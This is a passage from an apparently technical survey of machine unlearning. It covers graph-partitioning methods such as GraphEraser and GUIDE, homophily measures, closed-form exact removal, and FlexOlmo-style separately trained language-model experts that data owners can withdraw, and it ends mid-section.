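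The developer could keep the links by copying each node's neighbours into its shard, much as SAFE lets shards share data. But if every node has four neighbours, 17 nodes lie within two links of any given node, including itself. Random sharding spreads those 17 over about 12 of the 20 shards, so one withdrawal would require retraining about 12 constituents.

People may also want to withdraw a single link, for instance to hide a friendship. If both ends are in one shard, the developer retrains that shard's constituent. If the developer had already cut the link, no constituent trained on it, so nothing needs retraining.

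### GraphEraser keeps linked nodes together

*Graph Unlearning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced GraphEraser, which splits a graph into shards based on its structure rather than at random. It has two partition methods, one that uses only the links and one that also uses the nodes' features.

The link-based method adapts label propagation, which normally gives each node a random shard number, then repeatedly changes each node's number to the most common one among its neighbours until tightly linked groups share a number. These groups can be very uneven: on Cora's training graph, the largest had 113 nodes and the smallest had two. Partitioning saves little retraining when data is removed from a large shard, so Chen and colleagues cap the shard size. In each of up to 30 rounds, they list every pairing of a node with a shard that contains some of its neighbours. They sort the pairings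 by the number of those neighbours, from most to fewest, then go through the list in order, moving each node to its paired shard unless that shard is full.

The other method uses a pretrained graph neural network to turn each node into a vector that reflects its features and links. The developer then runs k-means on these vectors with the same kind of cap on shard size, placing the nodes closest to a centre first. Without the cap, one shard of Cora held 10% of the nodes and another held 1%.

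Both methods let a record influence where other records go, as IDSISA's clustering does. Chen and colleagues do not redo the partition after a removal, and they accept that this makes GraphEraser approximate. They argue that the law requires only deletion from the partitioned data, since a search engine can drop a result without rerunning its ranking. They also tested an attack that compares the models before and after a removal to tell whether a node was deleted. Its AUC, where 0.5 means guessing, never exceeded 0.520 and was always within 0.01 of the AUC after a full repartition. This is weak evidence, because the attack does badly against sharded systems in general.

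GraphEraser also fits a weight for each constituent. The developer chooses the weights α_1, …, α_S, which cannot be negative and must sum to one, so that the weighted average of the constituents' scores predicts the labels of a sample of training nodes as well as possible. If someone withdraws a node from the sample, the developer has to fit the weights again, which took between 1.3 and 33 seconds. Fitting the weights on a tenth of the training nodes worked about as well as using all of them.

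Bourtoule and colleagues judged a trained controller not worthwhile for ordinary data, but on graphs it can matter as much as the partition. With GCN on Cora, random shards reached 18.8% accuracy by majority vote, 33.7% by averaging and 50.9% with learned weights. Link-based shards with learned weights reached 67.6%, compared with 73.9% for a single model trained on the whole graph.

Removal was about four times faster than full retraining on Cora, split into 20 shards, and 36 times faster on Physics, a network of 34,493 co-authors split into 100 shards. Partitioning Physics took 40 seconds by links and eight minutes by vectors, but the developer does this only once.

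### When random shards are enough

Chen and colleagues suggest a test for whether random shards are enough. The developer trains an ordinary neural network on node features alone and compares its accuracy with that of a graph network trained on the whole graph. If the two are about equally accurate, the links contribute little and random shards should be enough. The table shows their results for GAT, with learned weights in both sharded systems. PubMed and CiteSeer are citation networks, and CS is another co-author network.

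| Dataset | Features only | GAT, whole graph | GAT, random shards | GAT, shards by vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 65.7% | 82.3% | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| CiteSeer | 58.7% | 69.1% | 63.1% | 74.6% |
| PubMed | 86.8% | 85.1% | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| CS | 92.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% | 90.6% |
| Physics | 95.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% | 92.5% |

The test works for GAT. On Cora and CiteSeer, the links add 10 to 17 points, and GraphEraser clearly beats random shards. On the other three datasets, the links add almost nothing, and the choice of shards changes the result by at most 2.4 points. As Chen and colleagues deleted up to 90% of the links in Cora and CiteSeer, GraphEraser's lead over random shards usually shrank.

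The test fails for GCN. On Physics, the features-only network scored 95.0% and GCN on the whole graph 94.7%, so a developer following the test would choose random shards. But GCN scored only 74.7% on random shards and 85.8% on link-based shards. Chen and colleagues suspect that GCN suffers most from partitioning because it divides by each node's number of links, which partitioning changes. If a features-only network is as good as the graph network, the developer would do better to discard the links and train the features-only network on ordinary shards.

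### GUIDE balances the labels and invents missing neighbours

Wang, Huai and Wang (2023), in *Inductive Graph Unlearning*, point out that GraphEraser assumes a transductive setting, in which the nodes it will classify are already in the graph during training, with their features and links but without their labels. In the inductive setting, the nodes to be classified arrive after training, as new accounts and payments do. Each shard then has much less to learn from, because it cannot use the links between its own nodes and the unlabelled ones.

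Wang and colleagues' system, GUIDE, first changes the partition. Papers that cite each other tend to share a subject, so a shard built from one community may contain mostly one label, the same problem as giving the dog website its own shard. GUIDE aims to put |C_s|/S nodes of each class s in every shard, where |C_s| is the number of nodes in the class and S is the number of shards, and cuts as few links as it can within that limit. Solving this exactly is too slow, so GUIDE uses two approximations, a fast one and a slower one that balances the labels better. On Cora these took 0.24 and 2.85 seconds, compared with 5.4 and 10.1 seconds for GraphEraser's two methods.

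GUIDE then repairs the shards. The developer records how many links each node has before partitioning the graph, then adds an invented neighbour for each link the node lost, using only the node's own features. The invented neighbour's vector can be all zeros, a copy of the node's vector, or that vector multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. The invented nodes take part in message passing but are excluded from the training error.

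To combine predictions, GUIDE weights each constituent model by how closely its shard's graph resembles the graph of new nodes. Each weight depends on only one shard, so removing data from a shard never requires recalculating the other shards' weights. The gain in accuracy over a plain average is tiny (71.3% against 71.1% with GraphSAGE on Cora).

The table gives their inductive results on Cora with 20 shards. Each range covers the two versions of a method. GATv2 is a later variant of GAT.

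| Network | Whole graph | Random shards | GraphEraser | GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATv2 | 88.9% | 31.2% | 37–44% | 67–68% |
| GraphSAGE | 92.7% | 53.7% | 44–54% | 71–72% |
| GIN | 87.1% | 56.5% | 66–68% | 76–77% |

The 31.2% is close to what a model would score by always predicting Cora's largest field, which holds about 30% of the papers. Models also seem to have predicted only the largest class on larger graphs with 100 shards. With random shards, GAT, GATv2 and a third attention network all scored exactly 44.67% on DBLP, a citation network, and 22.79% on CS. GUIDE raised GATv2's score on CS to 73%, 14 points below the 87% of a single model.

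Wang and colleagues also tested GUIDE on spotting illicit transactions in a network of about 200,000 Bitcoin transactions. They trained on the first 30 of the data's 49 periods and tested on the last 15. For the first eight test periods, GUIDE performed close to a model trained without shards, and in one of them it beat the other sharded methods by more than ten points. In the last seven, which contain very few illicit transactions, all the methods had similar F1 scores.

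GUIDE's advantage depends on the inductive setting. When Wang and colleagues made the unlabelled nodes visible during training, GUIDE did about as well as random shards on average, and GraphEraser did worse. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' results. Wang and colleagues say they averaged over ten random splits of the data, whereas GraphEraser's original tests used one fixed split, and did not retune the networks for this setting. A developer should therefore repeat the comparison on several splits of their own data.

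These results also undermine the features-only test. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a features-only network reached 87.5% on Cora, within two points of GATv2 on the whole graph, so random shards should be enough according to the test. But GATv2 lost 58 points with random shards.

GUIDE is also approximate, because it keeps the original partition after a removal. The repair adds another small leak, because when someone withdraws, their former neighbours in other shards are still linked to invented nodes that stand in for them. These nodes are evidence that a link once existed. To remove this trace, the developer would have to delete the invented nodes and retrain those shards too.

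### How much of the loss comes from cut links

Wang and colleagues tested the repair on Cora by comparing four kinds of training data: the whole graph, shards with their real missing neighbours put back, shards with the links simply cut, and shards with invented neighbours. Putting the real neighbours back breaks the isolation between shards, so that version is included only for comparison. The table shows results for the faster partition and the randomly scaled neighbours.

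| Network | Whole graph | Real neighbours restored | Links cut | Invented neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 92.7% | 77.3% | 60.0% | 71.3% |
| GIN | 87.1% | 79.3% | 70.1% | 76.4% |
| GAT | 89.0% | 70.5% | 49.6% | 66.3% |

GraphSAGE lost 32.7 points in all. Restoring the real neighbours recovered about 17 of these, so cut links caused that part of the loss. The other 15 or so mostly reflect having fewer examples. Cut links also caused slightly more than half the loss for GIN and GAT. Invented neighbours recovered between two thirds and four fifths of the loss from cut links.

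The split is only rough, because restoring direct neighbours doesn't restore links further away, and their absence may account for some of the loss that looks like a shortage of examples. But a shortage of examples can do great damage on its own. The features-only network, which uses no links, fell from 87.5% on the whole dataset to 52.5% with random shards. Each shard has about 15 papers per field, while each paper's feature vector has 1,433 entries. Repairing links can't fix this, so on a graph this small the developer should use fewer shards. With ten shards on CS, which has 18,333 nodes, GUIDE came close to a single model, but it fell further behind as the number of shards rose to 100.

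The best kind of invented neighbour depends on the graph neural network. Neighbours with all-zero features suited GraphSAGE, while copies of the node suited GIN. Copying makes sense only if linked nodes resemble each other. They usually do in citation and co-author networks, which make up most of the graphs on which Wang and colleagues tested GUIDE.

### Homophily and how to measure it

Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share a label, and heterophily is the opposite. The simplest measure, edge homophily, is the share of links whose two ends have the same label:

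h_edge = (links joining nodes with the same label) / (all links)

The trouble is that links can match by chance. If nearly all the nodes belong to one class, nearly all links will join two nodes of that class, even if people choose their links with no regard to class. Adjusted homophily corrects for this:

h_adj = (h_edge − Σ p_k²) / (1 − Σ p_k²)

where p_k is the share of all link ends that belong to nodes of class k. The sum Σ p_k² is the edge homophily to expect if every node kept its number of links but the links joined nodes at random. A score of 1 means that every link matches, 0 means that links match no more often than chance, and a negative score means that they match less often.

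*Closed-Form Node Classification with Exact Graph Unlearning* (Gaur and Sharma, 2026) reports both measures for a range of graphs. The Questions graph links users of a question-and-answer site, Tolokers links crowd workers who did the same tasks, and Minesweeper is an artificial graph based on the game. Roman-empire links words in an encyclopedia article by their grammar.

| Graph | Edge homophily | Adjusted homophily |
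|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| ogbn-arxiv (papers) | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Minesweeper | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Tolokers | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Questions | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Roman-empire | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Questions has higher edge homophily than Cora, but its links join nodes of the same class only about as often as random links would, roughly 84% of the time. Questions has only two classes, and the two scores together imply that Σ p_k² is about 0.84, so one class has about 91% of the link ends.

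Adjusted homophily can also be misleading. Gaur and Sharma found that on the Questions dataset, a simple method that mostly smooths features across links works better than their method for heterophilic graphs. They suggest that a few nodes with very many links distort the score.

### Heterophily does not mean a lack of communities

Edge homophily and adjusted homophily don't measure how many links a partition would cut. In a marketplace where every link joins a buyer to a seller, and people trade only within their own country, no link matches if the label is "buyer" or "seller". Edge homophily is then 0 and adjusted homophily is −1 (with only two classes, each has half the link ends). But making each country a shard cuts no links, and every shard contains both labels. This heterophilic graph has the modular structure that partitioned training needs.

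A graph can also score high on both measures and still not divide cleanly into many shards. In a network where people link at random within their own political party, every link joins two people with the same label, so both measures equal 1. If there are two parties, the network separates cleanly into only two groups. A developer who wants 20 shards has to cut many links within each party, and each shard then contains a single label.

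It's therefore better to measure the partition directly. The developer can run the partition algorithm and compare the share of links it cuts with the 95% that 20 random shards would cut. They should also check the mix of labels in each shard. Both checks are quick and require no training. Homophily is still useful for deciding what kind of model to train and whether copying neighbours is a sensible repair.

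### Results across more graphs

*OpenGU* (Fan, Ai and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 16 graph unlearning methods and 37 datasets. One test deleted 10% of the nodes and measured how well each method then classified nodes. The methods all used a simple network that smooths features over links. The table compares GraphEraser and GUIDE with the best method that doesn't use shards, which differs from row to row. The benchmark classes Flickr, which links images, and Chameleon, which links Wikipedia pages, as heterophilic.

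| Graph | GraphEraser | GUIDE | Best method without shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.1% | 73.9% | 89.3% |
| CiteSeer | 73.6% | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| PubMed | 84.7% | 84.0% | 86.9% |
| CS | 91.2% | 87.0% | 93.2% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 62.7% | Out of memory | 67.2% |
| Flickr | 46.9% | Out of memory | 49.5% |
| Chameleon | 45.2% | 43.4% | 61.9% |
| Minesweeper | 80.5% | 44.7% | 81.2% |
| Tolokers | 78.4% | 44.1% | 79.3% |

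GraphRevoker, a third partition method in the benchmark, scored almost the same as GraphEraser on every graph. The sharded methods trail on all nine graphs, by far the most on Chameleon. The Chameleon result fits the idea that heterophilic graphs are harder to partition, but on Flickr, which is also heterophilic, the gap is less than three points. Chameleon also has only 2,277 nodes, with about 32 links each, so it would be hard to split whatever its labels.

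The comparison doesn't include a model retrained from scratch, so the gaps are hard to interpret. The best unsharded methods are all approximate, and a method that barely changes the original model would score well here without having removed much.

The Minesweeper and Tolokers results are of little use for judging partitioning. Two unsharded methods scored exactly 80.85% on Minesweeper with no variation between runs, which suggests that they always predicted the larger class, and most other methods scored about the same. GUIDE's much lower 44.7% is the score that the same constant guess would get on macro-averaged F1, which gives both classes equal weight, and the same is true of its 44.1% on Tolokers. The benchmark also lists Minesweeper, Tolokers and Questions as homophilic, although their adjusted homophily is close to zero, so these labels are not a reliable guide for a developer choosing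 a comparable graph.

Partitioning did much worse at predicting links, for example to suggest friends. Fan and colleagues deleted 10% of the links and scored each method by AUC. On DBLP, GraphEraser reached 74.5, GUIDE 65.3 and GraphRevoker 81.3, while the best unsharded method reached 92.6. On Physics, GUIDE scored 50.0, which is no better than guessing. These results are expected because the links are the training examples in this task, and no constituent trains on a cut link. Splitting the graph into 20 random shards would discard 95% of the links.

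None of these studies varies heterophily while keeping the number of shards fixed. Chen and colleagues came closest by deleting links, but that changes how much structure a graph has, and the remaining links join nodes with the same label about as often as before. Wang and colleagues varied the number of shards on one homophilic graph. A better experiment would keep the same nodes, links and communities, reassign the labels so that fewer and fewer links join nodes with the same label, and train with 20 shards each time. Without such an experiment, we can't tell how much of the loss on a graph like Chameleon comes from heterophily.

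### Exact removal without shards

Gaur and Sharma avoid the partition altogether by using models that a computer can solve for directly, without gradient descent. For graphs with an adjusted homophily of at least 0.2, they smooth the features over the links and then fit a ridge regression:

H = Ã^K X

W = (HᵀH + αI)⁻¹HᵀY

X contains the nodes' features, and Ã is the table of links, scaled by the number of links each node has. Multiplying by Ã replaces each node's features with a weighted average over itself and its neighbours, and the developer repeats this K times. Y contains the labels, α sets the penalty on large weights, and W contains the resulting weights. The two products in the second equation use only the training nodes.

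Deleting a node also changes the smoothed features of the nodes around it, so subtracting only the deleted node's terms, as in ordinary linear regression, is not enough. Gaur and Sharma's locality theorem shows that the change reaches only nodes within K links of those whose features or links the removal changed. The developer subtracts the old terms of the affected nodes, adds their new ones and solves for W again. The work grows with the number of affected nodes times the square of the number of features.

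Removing data may change every weight and the prediction for any node in the graph, but the developer only has to process the neighbourhood of the removed data. The result is the same as retraining on the remaining data. On ogbn-arxiv, which has 169,343 papers, the local update took about 2 milliseconds, compared with 40–66 milliseconds to solve the whole system again and about half an hour to retrain a graph network by gradient descent. The local update was 21 to 45 times faster than a full solve for removals of nodes, links or features.

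The neighbourhood can still include most of the graph. Removing 1,000 of the 11,701 nodes in WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, affected 97% of the nodes. The figure for PubMed was 42%.

Smoothing blurs the labels when neighbours differ, so Gaur and Sharma use a deeper model for graphs with an adjusted homophily below 0.2. Each layer smooths the current features, fits a ridge regression to the training labels, and appends the predictions to every node's features for the next layer. The last step compares each node with every training node using a kernel, a measure of similarity.

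The locality theorem covers only the first layer of this model. Withdrawing one node slightly changes the first layer's weights. The model multiplies every node's features by those weights, so the predictions it appends change for every node in the graph, and the second layer gets new inputs even at nodes far from the withdrawn one. The final comparison also involves all the training nodes. The removal is still exact, but the developer has to solve the whole model again. On Amazon-Ratings, a graph of 24,492 products, this took about a quarter to a third of a second, but the time for the last step grows with the cube of the number of training nodes.

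Updates stop being local because the model is deep and ends in a kernel. Heterophily matters only because it leads the developer to choose such a model. A developer could use the one-layer solver on a heterophilic graph and keep the updates local, but would probably lose accuracy. On Roman-empire, adding layers raised accuracy from 77.0% to 83.0%, although a tuned deep network trained by gradient descent reached 91.5%. On seven homophilic graphs, where the simpler solver was enough, Gaur and Sharma's method was within half a point of tuned networks on average.

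For a homophilic graph, this makes the one-layer solver a strong alternative to sharding. It cuts no links, needs no constituent models and gives an exact result. Its training is deterministic, so there is no random shard assignment for people to exploit by choosing deletions after seeing the model. Two details slightly limit the guarantee. Gaur and Sharma choose settings such as K and α on validation data, and a strict retraining would repeat that choice after each removal. On ogbn-arxiv, the weights also differed from retrained ones by up to 0.001 with 32-bit arithmetic, though the difference was negligible with 64-bit arithmetic.

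### How homophily can make forgetting harder

Homophily makes a deleted person's traits easier to infer. If most of someone's friends share their politics, a model retrained exactly without that person can still infer their politics from the friends who remain. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that friendship links could reveal a deleted node to someone with access to the models from before and after the removal. Gaur and Sharma tested TrendAttack, which tries to reconstruct deleted links from a model's outputs. On Cora and CiteSeer, the attack's AUC was 0.11 to 0.18 higher against approximate methods than against exact retraining. Exact retraining does not stop such attacks either, and Gaur and Sharma say that every network that combines neighbours' features is vulnerable to them.

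Approximate methods may also harm predictions for the nodes that stay. In *CUNO*, Zhang, Braytee and colleagues (2026) deleted up to half of the training nodes from Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, and compared several approximate methods with full retraining. With 20% of the nodes deleted, a retrained model averaged 74% accuracy. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the deleted nodes, averaged 20%, and an influence-based method called GIF averaged 34%. Their own method, which deletes nodes in stages starting with the hardest to forget, averaged 56%.

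They attribute the collapse to the dependence between nodes, since an update aimed at a deleted node also affects its neighbours through message passing. Homophily could make this worse. If a deleted paper and its neighbours share a field, pushing the model away from that field for the paper also does so for its neighbours. The experiment can't confirm this, because all three graphs are homophilic. The size of the collapse is also uncertain. Fan and colleagues deleted 10% of the nodes, and GIF still reached 82% on Cora, though with a simpler network.

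Sharded systems avoid this kind of damage because they retrain on the remaining data. In most tests, GraphEraser's accuracy barely changed until more than 10% of the nodes were deleted. With half of PubMed deleted, GCN's accuracy fell from 72% to 56%. But scattered deletions on this scale would still remove nodes from every shard.

A large withdrawal is much easier to handle when a whole community leaves together, as when one organisation pulls out of a shared project. Link-based shards suit this case because the departing nodes sit in a few shards and most of their links were to each other. When Chen and colleagues deleted nodes from a single community, GraphEraser's accuracy changed little. GUIDE would probably have to retrain more shards for the same request, because it splits up communities that would give a shard too many nodes of one label.

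## Training experts separately and joining them afterwards

When a whole community leaves a graph, the developer has few links to repair. Owners of text also often withdraw all their data at once. A newspaper whose licence expires takes back its entire archive, and a hospital that quits a project takes back all its records. The developer can therefore treat each owner as one removal unit and give it its own shard. But answering queries would then take too much computation, because with 20 shards, 20 complete language models would have to run for every token. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to train the parts separately and then join them into one model.

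### Forerunners

*DEMix Layers* (2021) describes a language model with a separate expert for each domain, such as legal or medical text. A developer can mix the experts to handle an unfamiliar kind of text, add one for a new domain, or remove one to limit the model's access to a domain. Each training text needs a domain label, and the experiments covered only a few large domains.

Branch-Train-Merge, from 2022, starts with one pretrained model. The developer makes several copies, trains each on different data, and averages their predictions. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, use it as a baseline and give a rule for weighting the copies:

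w_i(x) = exp(−L_i(x)/τ) / Σ_j exp(−L_j(x)/τ)

L_i(x) is copy i's error in predicting the text of the query x, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly the rule favours the best copies. A copy trained on code predicts queries containing a lot of code well, so it gets a large weight on them. The rule has no trained parameters, so a developer can drop a copy as cleanly as they could drop a SISA constituent. But the developer has to run every copy on every query before knowing which ones to use.

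*Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (Gururangan, Li and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for labels by clustering the documents and training one expert per cluster. Control experts trained on random groups of documents did worse. Dukler and colleagues found the opposite with images, where shards that mixed styles beat shards with a single style. This is probably because the language experts mostly handle queries close to their own cluster, while the image system averaged the scores of every group trained on a class, whatever the style of the photo.

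Branch-Train-MiX (BTX) copies the separately trained parts into a single mixture of experts. The developer then trains the whole model on everyone's data, so the parts are no longer isolated from one another's data.

### How FlexOlmo joins experts without joint training

FlexOlmo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities, joins the experts into one model without joint training.

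The developer first trains a public base model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of general web text, then gives each data owner a copy. Each of the model's 32 layers has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

Suppose one owner is a news publisher. The publisher copies the feed-forward network in each layer. The original becomes the public expert and the copy becomes the publisher's expert. The publisher freezes the public expert and all the attention layers, then trains only its own expert on 50 billion tokens of its own articles. Everything the model learns from those articles therefore goes into parameters that the publisher can later remove.

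The publisher also trains a short list of numbers called a router embedding, which determines which tokens go to its expert. For a token that the model represents as the vector x, expert i gets the score

s_i(x) = r_i · x + b_i

where r_i is the router embedding and b_i is a negative constant. The publisher starts r_i at the average of 1,000 of its documents, after an existing text encoder has turned each one into a vector. The router embedding of the public expert stays frozen, so all owners measure their scores against the same reference.

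The negative constant is needed because the publisher's expert competes only with the public expert during training, but also with the other owners' experts in the combined model. The constant limits the expert to tokens close to the publisher's own data. Without it, training could lead the model to use the expert for almost any token that looks slightly unlike general web text.

To join the parts, the developer puts all the experts side by side in each layer and stacks their router embeddings into one table. For each token, the model runs the highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The full version has eight experts, counting the public one, and runs four for each token, so 20 billion of its 37 billion parameters are active at a time. Each expert therefore has a little over 4 billion parameters, and all the experts share about 3 billion more, which come unchanged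 from the public model.

Most of the combined model's gain over the public model depends on training the new experts beside the frozen public expert. In a smaller experiment with four experts, the combined model scored 46.7 on average, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. When the owners continued training on their own data without the frozen public expert, the combined model scored 38.8. Removing the negative constant lowered the score by only about a point.

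When a data owner opts out, the developer deletes the owner's expert from every layer and that expert's row from the router table. Suppose a version of the model runs the two highest-scoring experts for each token, and one token scores 3 for maths, 2 for public, 1 for news and 0 for code. The model runs the maths and public experts on that token, but after the owner of the maths data leaves, it runs the public and news experts. Nobody has to retrain anything, but the news expert now helps with a token it would not have handled before.

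### How much the separate experts add

Shi and colleagues simulated seven owners of restricted data, with datasets of news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit posts. They tested the combined model on 31 tasks and report an average relative gain of 41% over the public model and 10.1% over Branch-Train-Merge, the best earlier merging method.

The 10.1% gain over Branch-Train-Merge matches the paper's results table, where FlexOlmo's average score is 52.4 and Branch-Train-Merge's is 47.6. The 41% gain over the public model does not match the table, where the public model's average is 42.4. That makes the gain 24%, or 30% in the smaller experiment with four experts.

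The gain is also very uneven.

| Test | Public model | Best single expert | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Writing code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Scientific literature | 48.1 | 52.0 | 54.3 |
| School and university exams (MMLU) | 55.9 | 56.5 | 60.4 |
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 68.7 | 64.7 | 70.8 |

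Maths and code account for half of the total gain, and the public model could do almost nothing in either. On maths, code and poems, the combined model does somewhat worse than the specialist expert on its own, so joining the experts loses some of what they learned. On exams and general questions, the combined model beats each individual expert by a few points, because no single owner's data was enough for those tests and the experts complement one another.

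### What opting out costs

Shi and colleagues tested opting out by deleting the news expert. The quality of the model's news writing fell, and its scores on unrelated tasks barely changed. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, said that an owner could leave "without any major damage at inference time" (Ai2, 2025).

News is an easy test of that claim because the public model scored 76.0 on news writing without any of the news data, only 4.7 points below the combined model. Maths would be a much harder test because none of the other six owners' experts scored above 13.6 on maths problems. Deleting the maths expert would probably remove most of the 40 points it added.

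The damage might also spread beyond maths. On a set of hard reasoning puzzles, the maths expert alone scored 45.6, about ten points above the public model and five above the next-best expert. A developer who depends on one owner for reasoning data should test the model without that owner's expert before signing a contract that lets the owner leave.

### What the comparison with joint training controls for

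To measure how much separate training reduces accuracy, Shi and colleagues also trained an ordinary mixture of experts on all the data together. They made this comparison only for the four-expert version, on 24 tasks. Training a full mixture takes about twice as much computation per token as FlexOlmo's method, so they trained the joint model twice, once with the same computation as FlexOlmo and once with the same data.

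| Model | Computation | Data | Average score | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexOlmo | 1× | All | 47.8 | 17.3 | 47.1 |
| Joint training | 1× | Half | 46.3 | 22.2 | 48.6 |
| Joint training | 2× | All | 51.5 | 27.0 | 54.4 |

FlexOlmo scores 1.5 points higher than a jointly trained model with the same computing budget. It scores 3.7 points lower than a joint model trained on the same data, but that model also uses twice the computation, so the gap can't be attributed to separate training alone. The tests used only 100 questions per subtask, so the 1.5-point lead is fairly weak evidence.

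Joint training did better on code and reasoning puzzles even with half the data. These tasks may benefit most from learning across domains, which separate training rules out.

In another comparison, the researchers added maths and code experts to a stronger public model that had trained on 4 trillion tokens. The resulting FlexOlmo model scored 52.8, while OLMo 2, Ai2's ordinary model built from the same starting point with the same amount of training computation, scored 49.8. But FlexOlmo used 2.5 times as much computation per query, so part of its lead may come from running a larger model.

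### What the guarantee covers

If the news publisher had never joined, the developer would have trained the same public model, and the other owners would have trained their experts beside it in the same way. Stacking those experts would have produced the combined model without the news expert. Deleting the news expert therefore gives a model from the same distribution as retraining without the publisher's data, which is exact unlearning without any retraining.

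The argument works only if nothing else in the model has learned from the publisher's data. Shi and colleagues offer an optional step that breaks this condition. Each owner trains a small classifier to tell its own documents from public ones, then uses it to pick the public documents that most resemble its own. After joining the experts, the developer tunes all the router embeddings together on these public documents, using 5 billion tokens. The publisher's data has then influenced the choice of tuning documents, and the other owners' embeddings have adjusted to the news expert.

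For exact removal, the developer has to redo the tuning from the untuned embeddings, without the publisher's expert and its stand-ins. That takes a tenth of the tokens needed to train one expert. The developer could instead skip the tuning, which lowers the average score from 52.4 to 51.3.

The guarantee covers only the removal of an owner's whole dataset. If one patient withdraws their records, the hospital has to retrain its expert on 50 billion tokens, about 4% of all the tokens used to train the system. The hospital could retrain on less by dividing its data into slices. Removing a page from the public data means retraining the whole system, as with any public base model.

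### What escapes the guarantee

Deleting an expert does not remove the influence of copies of its data in other sets. Shi and colleagues designed their sets not to overlap, but real owners cannot easily check for overlap without showing one another their data. The researchers built their news set from the pages in a large web collection that a classifier labelled as news, and left the rest in the public set. A blog post that reproduces a whole newspaper article could easily stay in the public set. If the newspaper then withdrew its data, the article would still influence the base model and, through it, every expert.

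As with exact unlearning in general, the model may still have learned the same facts from independent sources, such as an election result that thousands of other websites covered.

Any later training of the combined model also weakens the guarantee. If a developer joins the experts and then fine-tunes the whole model to follow instructions, the news expert affects the model's outputs, so it affects every gradient and, through the gradients, the other experts and the shared layers. Deleting the news expert afterwards doesn't undo those changes, for the same reason that subtracting one logged update fails in ordinary training. To remove the publisher's data exactly, the developer needs a copy of the model's parts saved before the fine-tuning, and has to repeat the fine-tuning without the news expert.

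An owner also cannot recall weights that other people have already downloaded, and those people can extract training data from them. Shi and colleagues prompted three models with the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the maths set. They counted a document as extracted if any of ten continuations was at least 90% similar to the original. The extraction rate was 1.6% for an ordinary model trained on the maths data, 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the maths expert, and 0.1% for the public model, which was not trained on the data but could still produce some very predictable text.

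They think the maths rate is probably an upper bound because the maths set was the smallest and its expert went over the data three times. But their data table lists the Reddit set as half the size, with 9.9 billion tokens. Training on 50 billion tokens would mean about five passes over the Reddit set, so its rate could be higher. For private data, they recommend that owners train their experts with differential privacy, but they did not measure how much this would reduce accuracy.

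### Smaller experts for Danish institutions

Each new FlexOlmo expert adds more than 4 billion parameters, so the model soon becomes too large for a small organisation's hardware. This was a problem for Danish Foundation Models, a project that builds open language models for Danish and wants users to download only the parts that cover the languages and subjects they need. Hospitals, universities and public bodies hold much of the text that such models need but often cannot share it, according to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026). Ai2 had no part in the project's research.

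*FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) shrinks each finished expert by subtracting the public expert's weights and keeping only a compressed version of the difference. The rank chosen for the compressed version sets how many independent patterns of change it can hold. Each unit of rank takes about 1.5 million parameters, so an expert of rank 64 has 93 million, compared with 4.33 billion for a full expert.

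They compressed six of the experts Ai2 had released, choosing each one's rank separately. With four experts active, the combined model shrank from 33.27 billion parameters to 10.75 billion, and its average score rose from 45.5 to 47.2. The maths expert needed a rank of 2,048, while a rank of 1 was enough for news.

A news expert compressed to 0.03% of its original size can hardly hold much of what it learned from the publisher's articles. The average score covers six groups of tests of general knowledge and reasoning, none of which measures news or code writing. Compression may have raised the scores partly by discarding changes that had made the experts worse at general tasks. An owner who joins so that the model learns its subject should test performance on that subject before accepting a very small expert.

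Their results also suggest that developers should be careful about running too many experts at once. Shi and colleagues found that MMLU scores levelled off after four active experts. When Pirchert and colleagues ran all seven released full-size experts, including the public one, the MMLU score fell to 51.0, from 55.2 with four active. They had not tuned the router, which may explain the difference.

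Compression preserves the removal guarantee because each small expert depends only on its owner's data and the public model. The developer can delete a small expert as easily as an uncompressed one.

### Joining experts after instruction training

FlexOlmo's experts learn by predicting text. A chatbot also needs to learn to follow instructions, reason and use tools, which developers usually teach at the end of training, in a stage called post-training. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extend separate training to this stage in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, with a method called BAR. They trained experts for maths, code, tool use and safety on top of a 7-billion-parameter model.

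Freezing all the shared layers, as FlexOlmo does, no longer works. A tool-use expert trained this way scored 20.3 on tool use, about the same as a model with no tool training, because it couldn't learn the new symbols that mark a tool call. It scored 46.4 when the researchers also trained the layers that read and write tokens. Reinforcement learning, which they used for maths and code, required training the attention layers as well.

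Each expert therefore ends up with its own version of the shared layers. To join the experts, the researchers average these versions, then train a router on a 5% sample of the instruction data from all four domains. The combined model scored 49.1 overall. Repeating the post-training on all domains together gave 47.8, and repeating an earlier training stage as well gave 50.5.

Joining the experts averages their shared layers, so deleting only the maths expert would leave traces of the maths data in those layers. If the developer has kept each expert's version of the shared layers, they can easily remove the traces by averaging the remaining three versions and training the router again on the remaining data. The result is the model they would have built without the maths data. If they have kept only the average, they can't separate out the maths expert's contribution.

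The researchers did not test deleting experts, but they added them one at a time. Adding the safety expert last raised the safety score from 74.9 to 94.0 and changed the maths, code and tool-use scores by less than two points. Removing it would presumably reverse these changes. That should worry developers who publish such models, since anyone who can delete an owner's expert can also delete the safety expert.

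### Designs that mix the experts more

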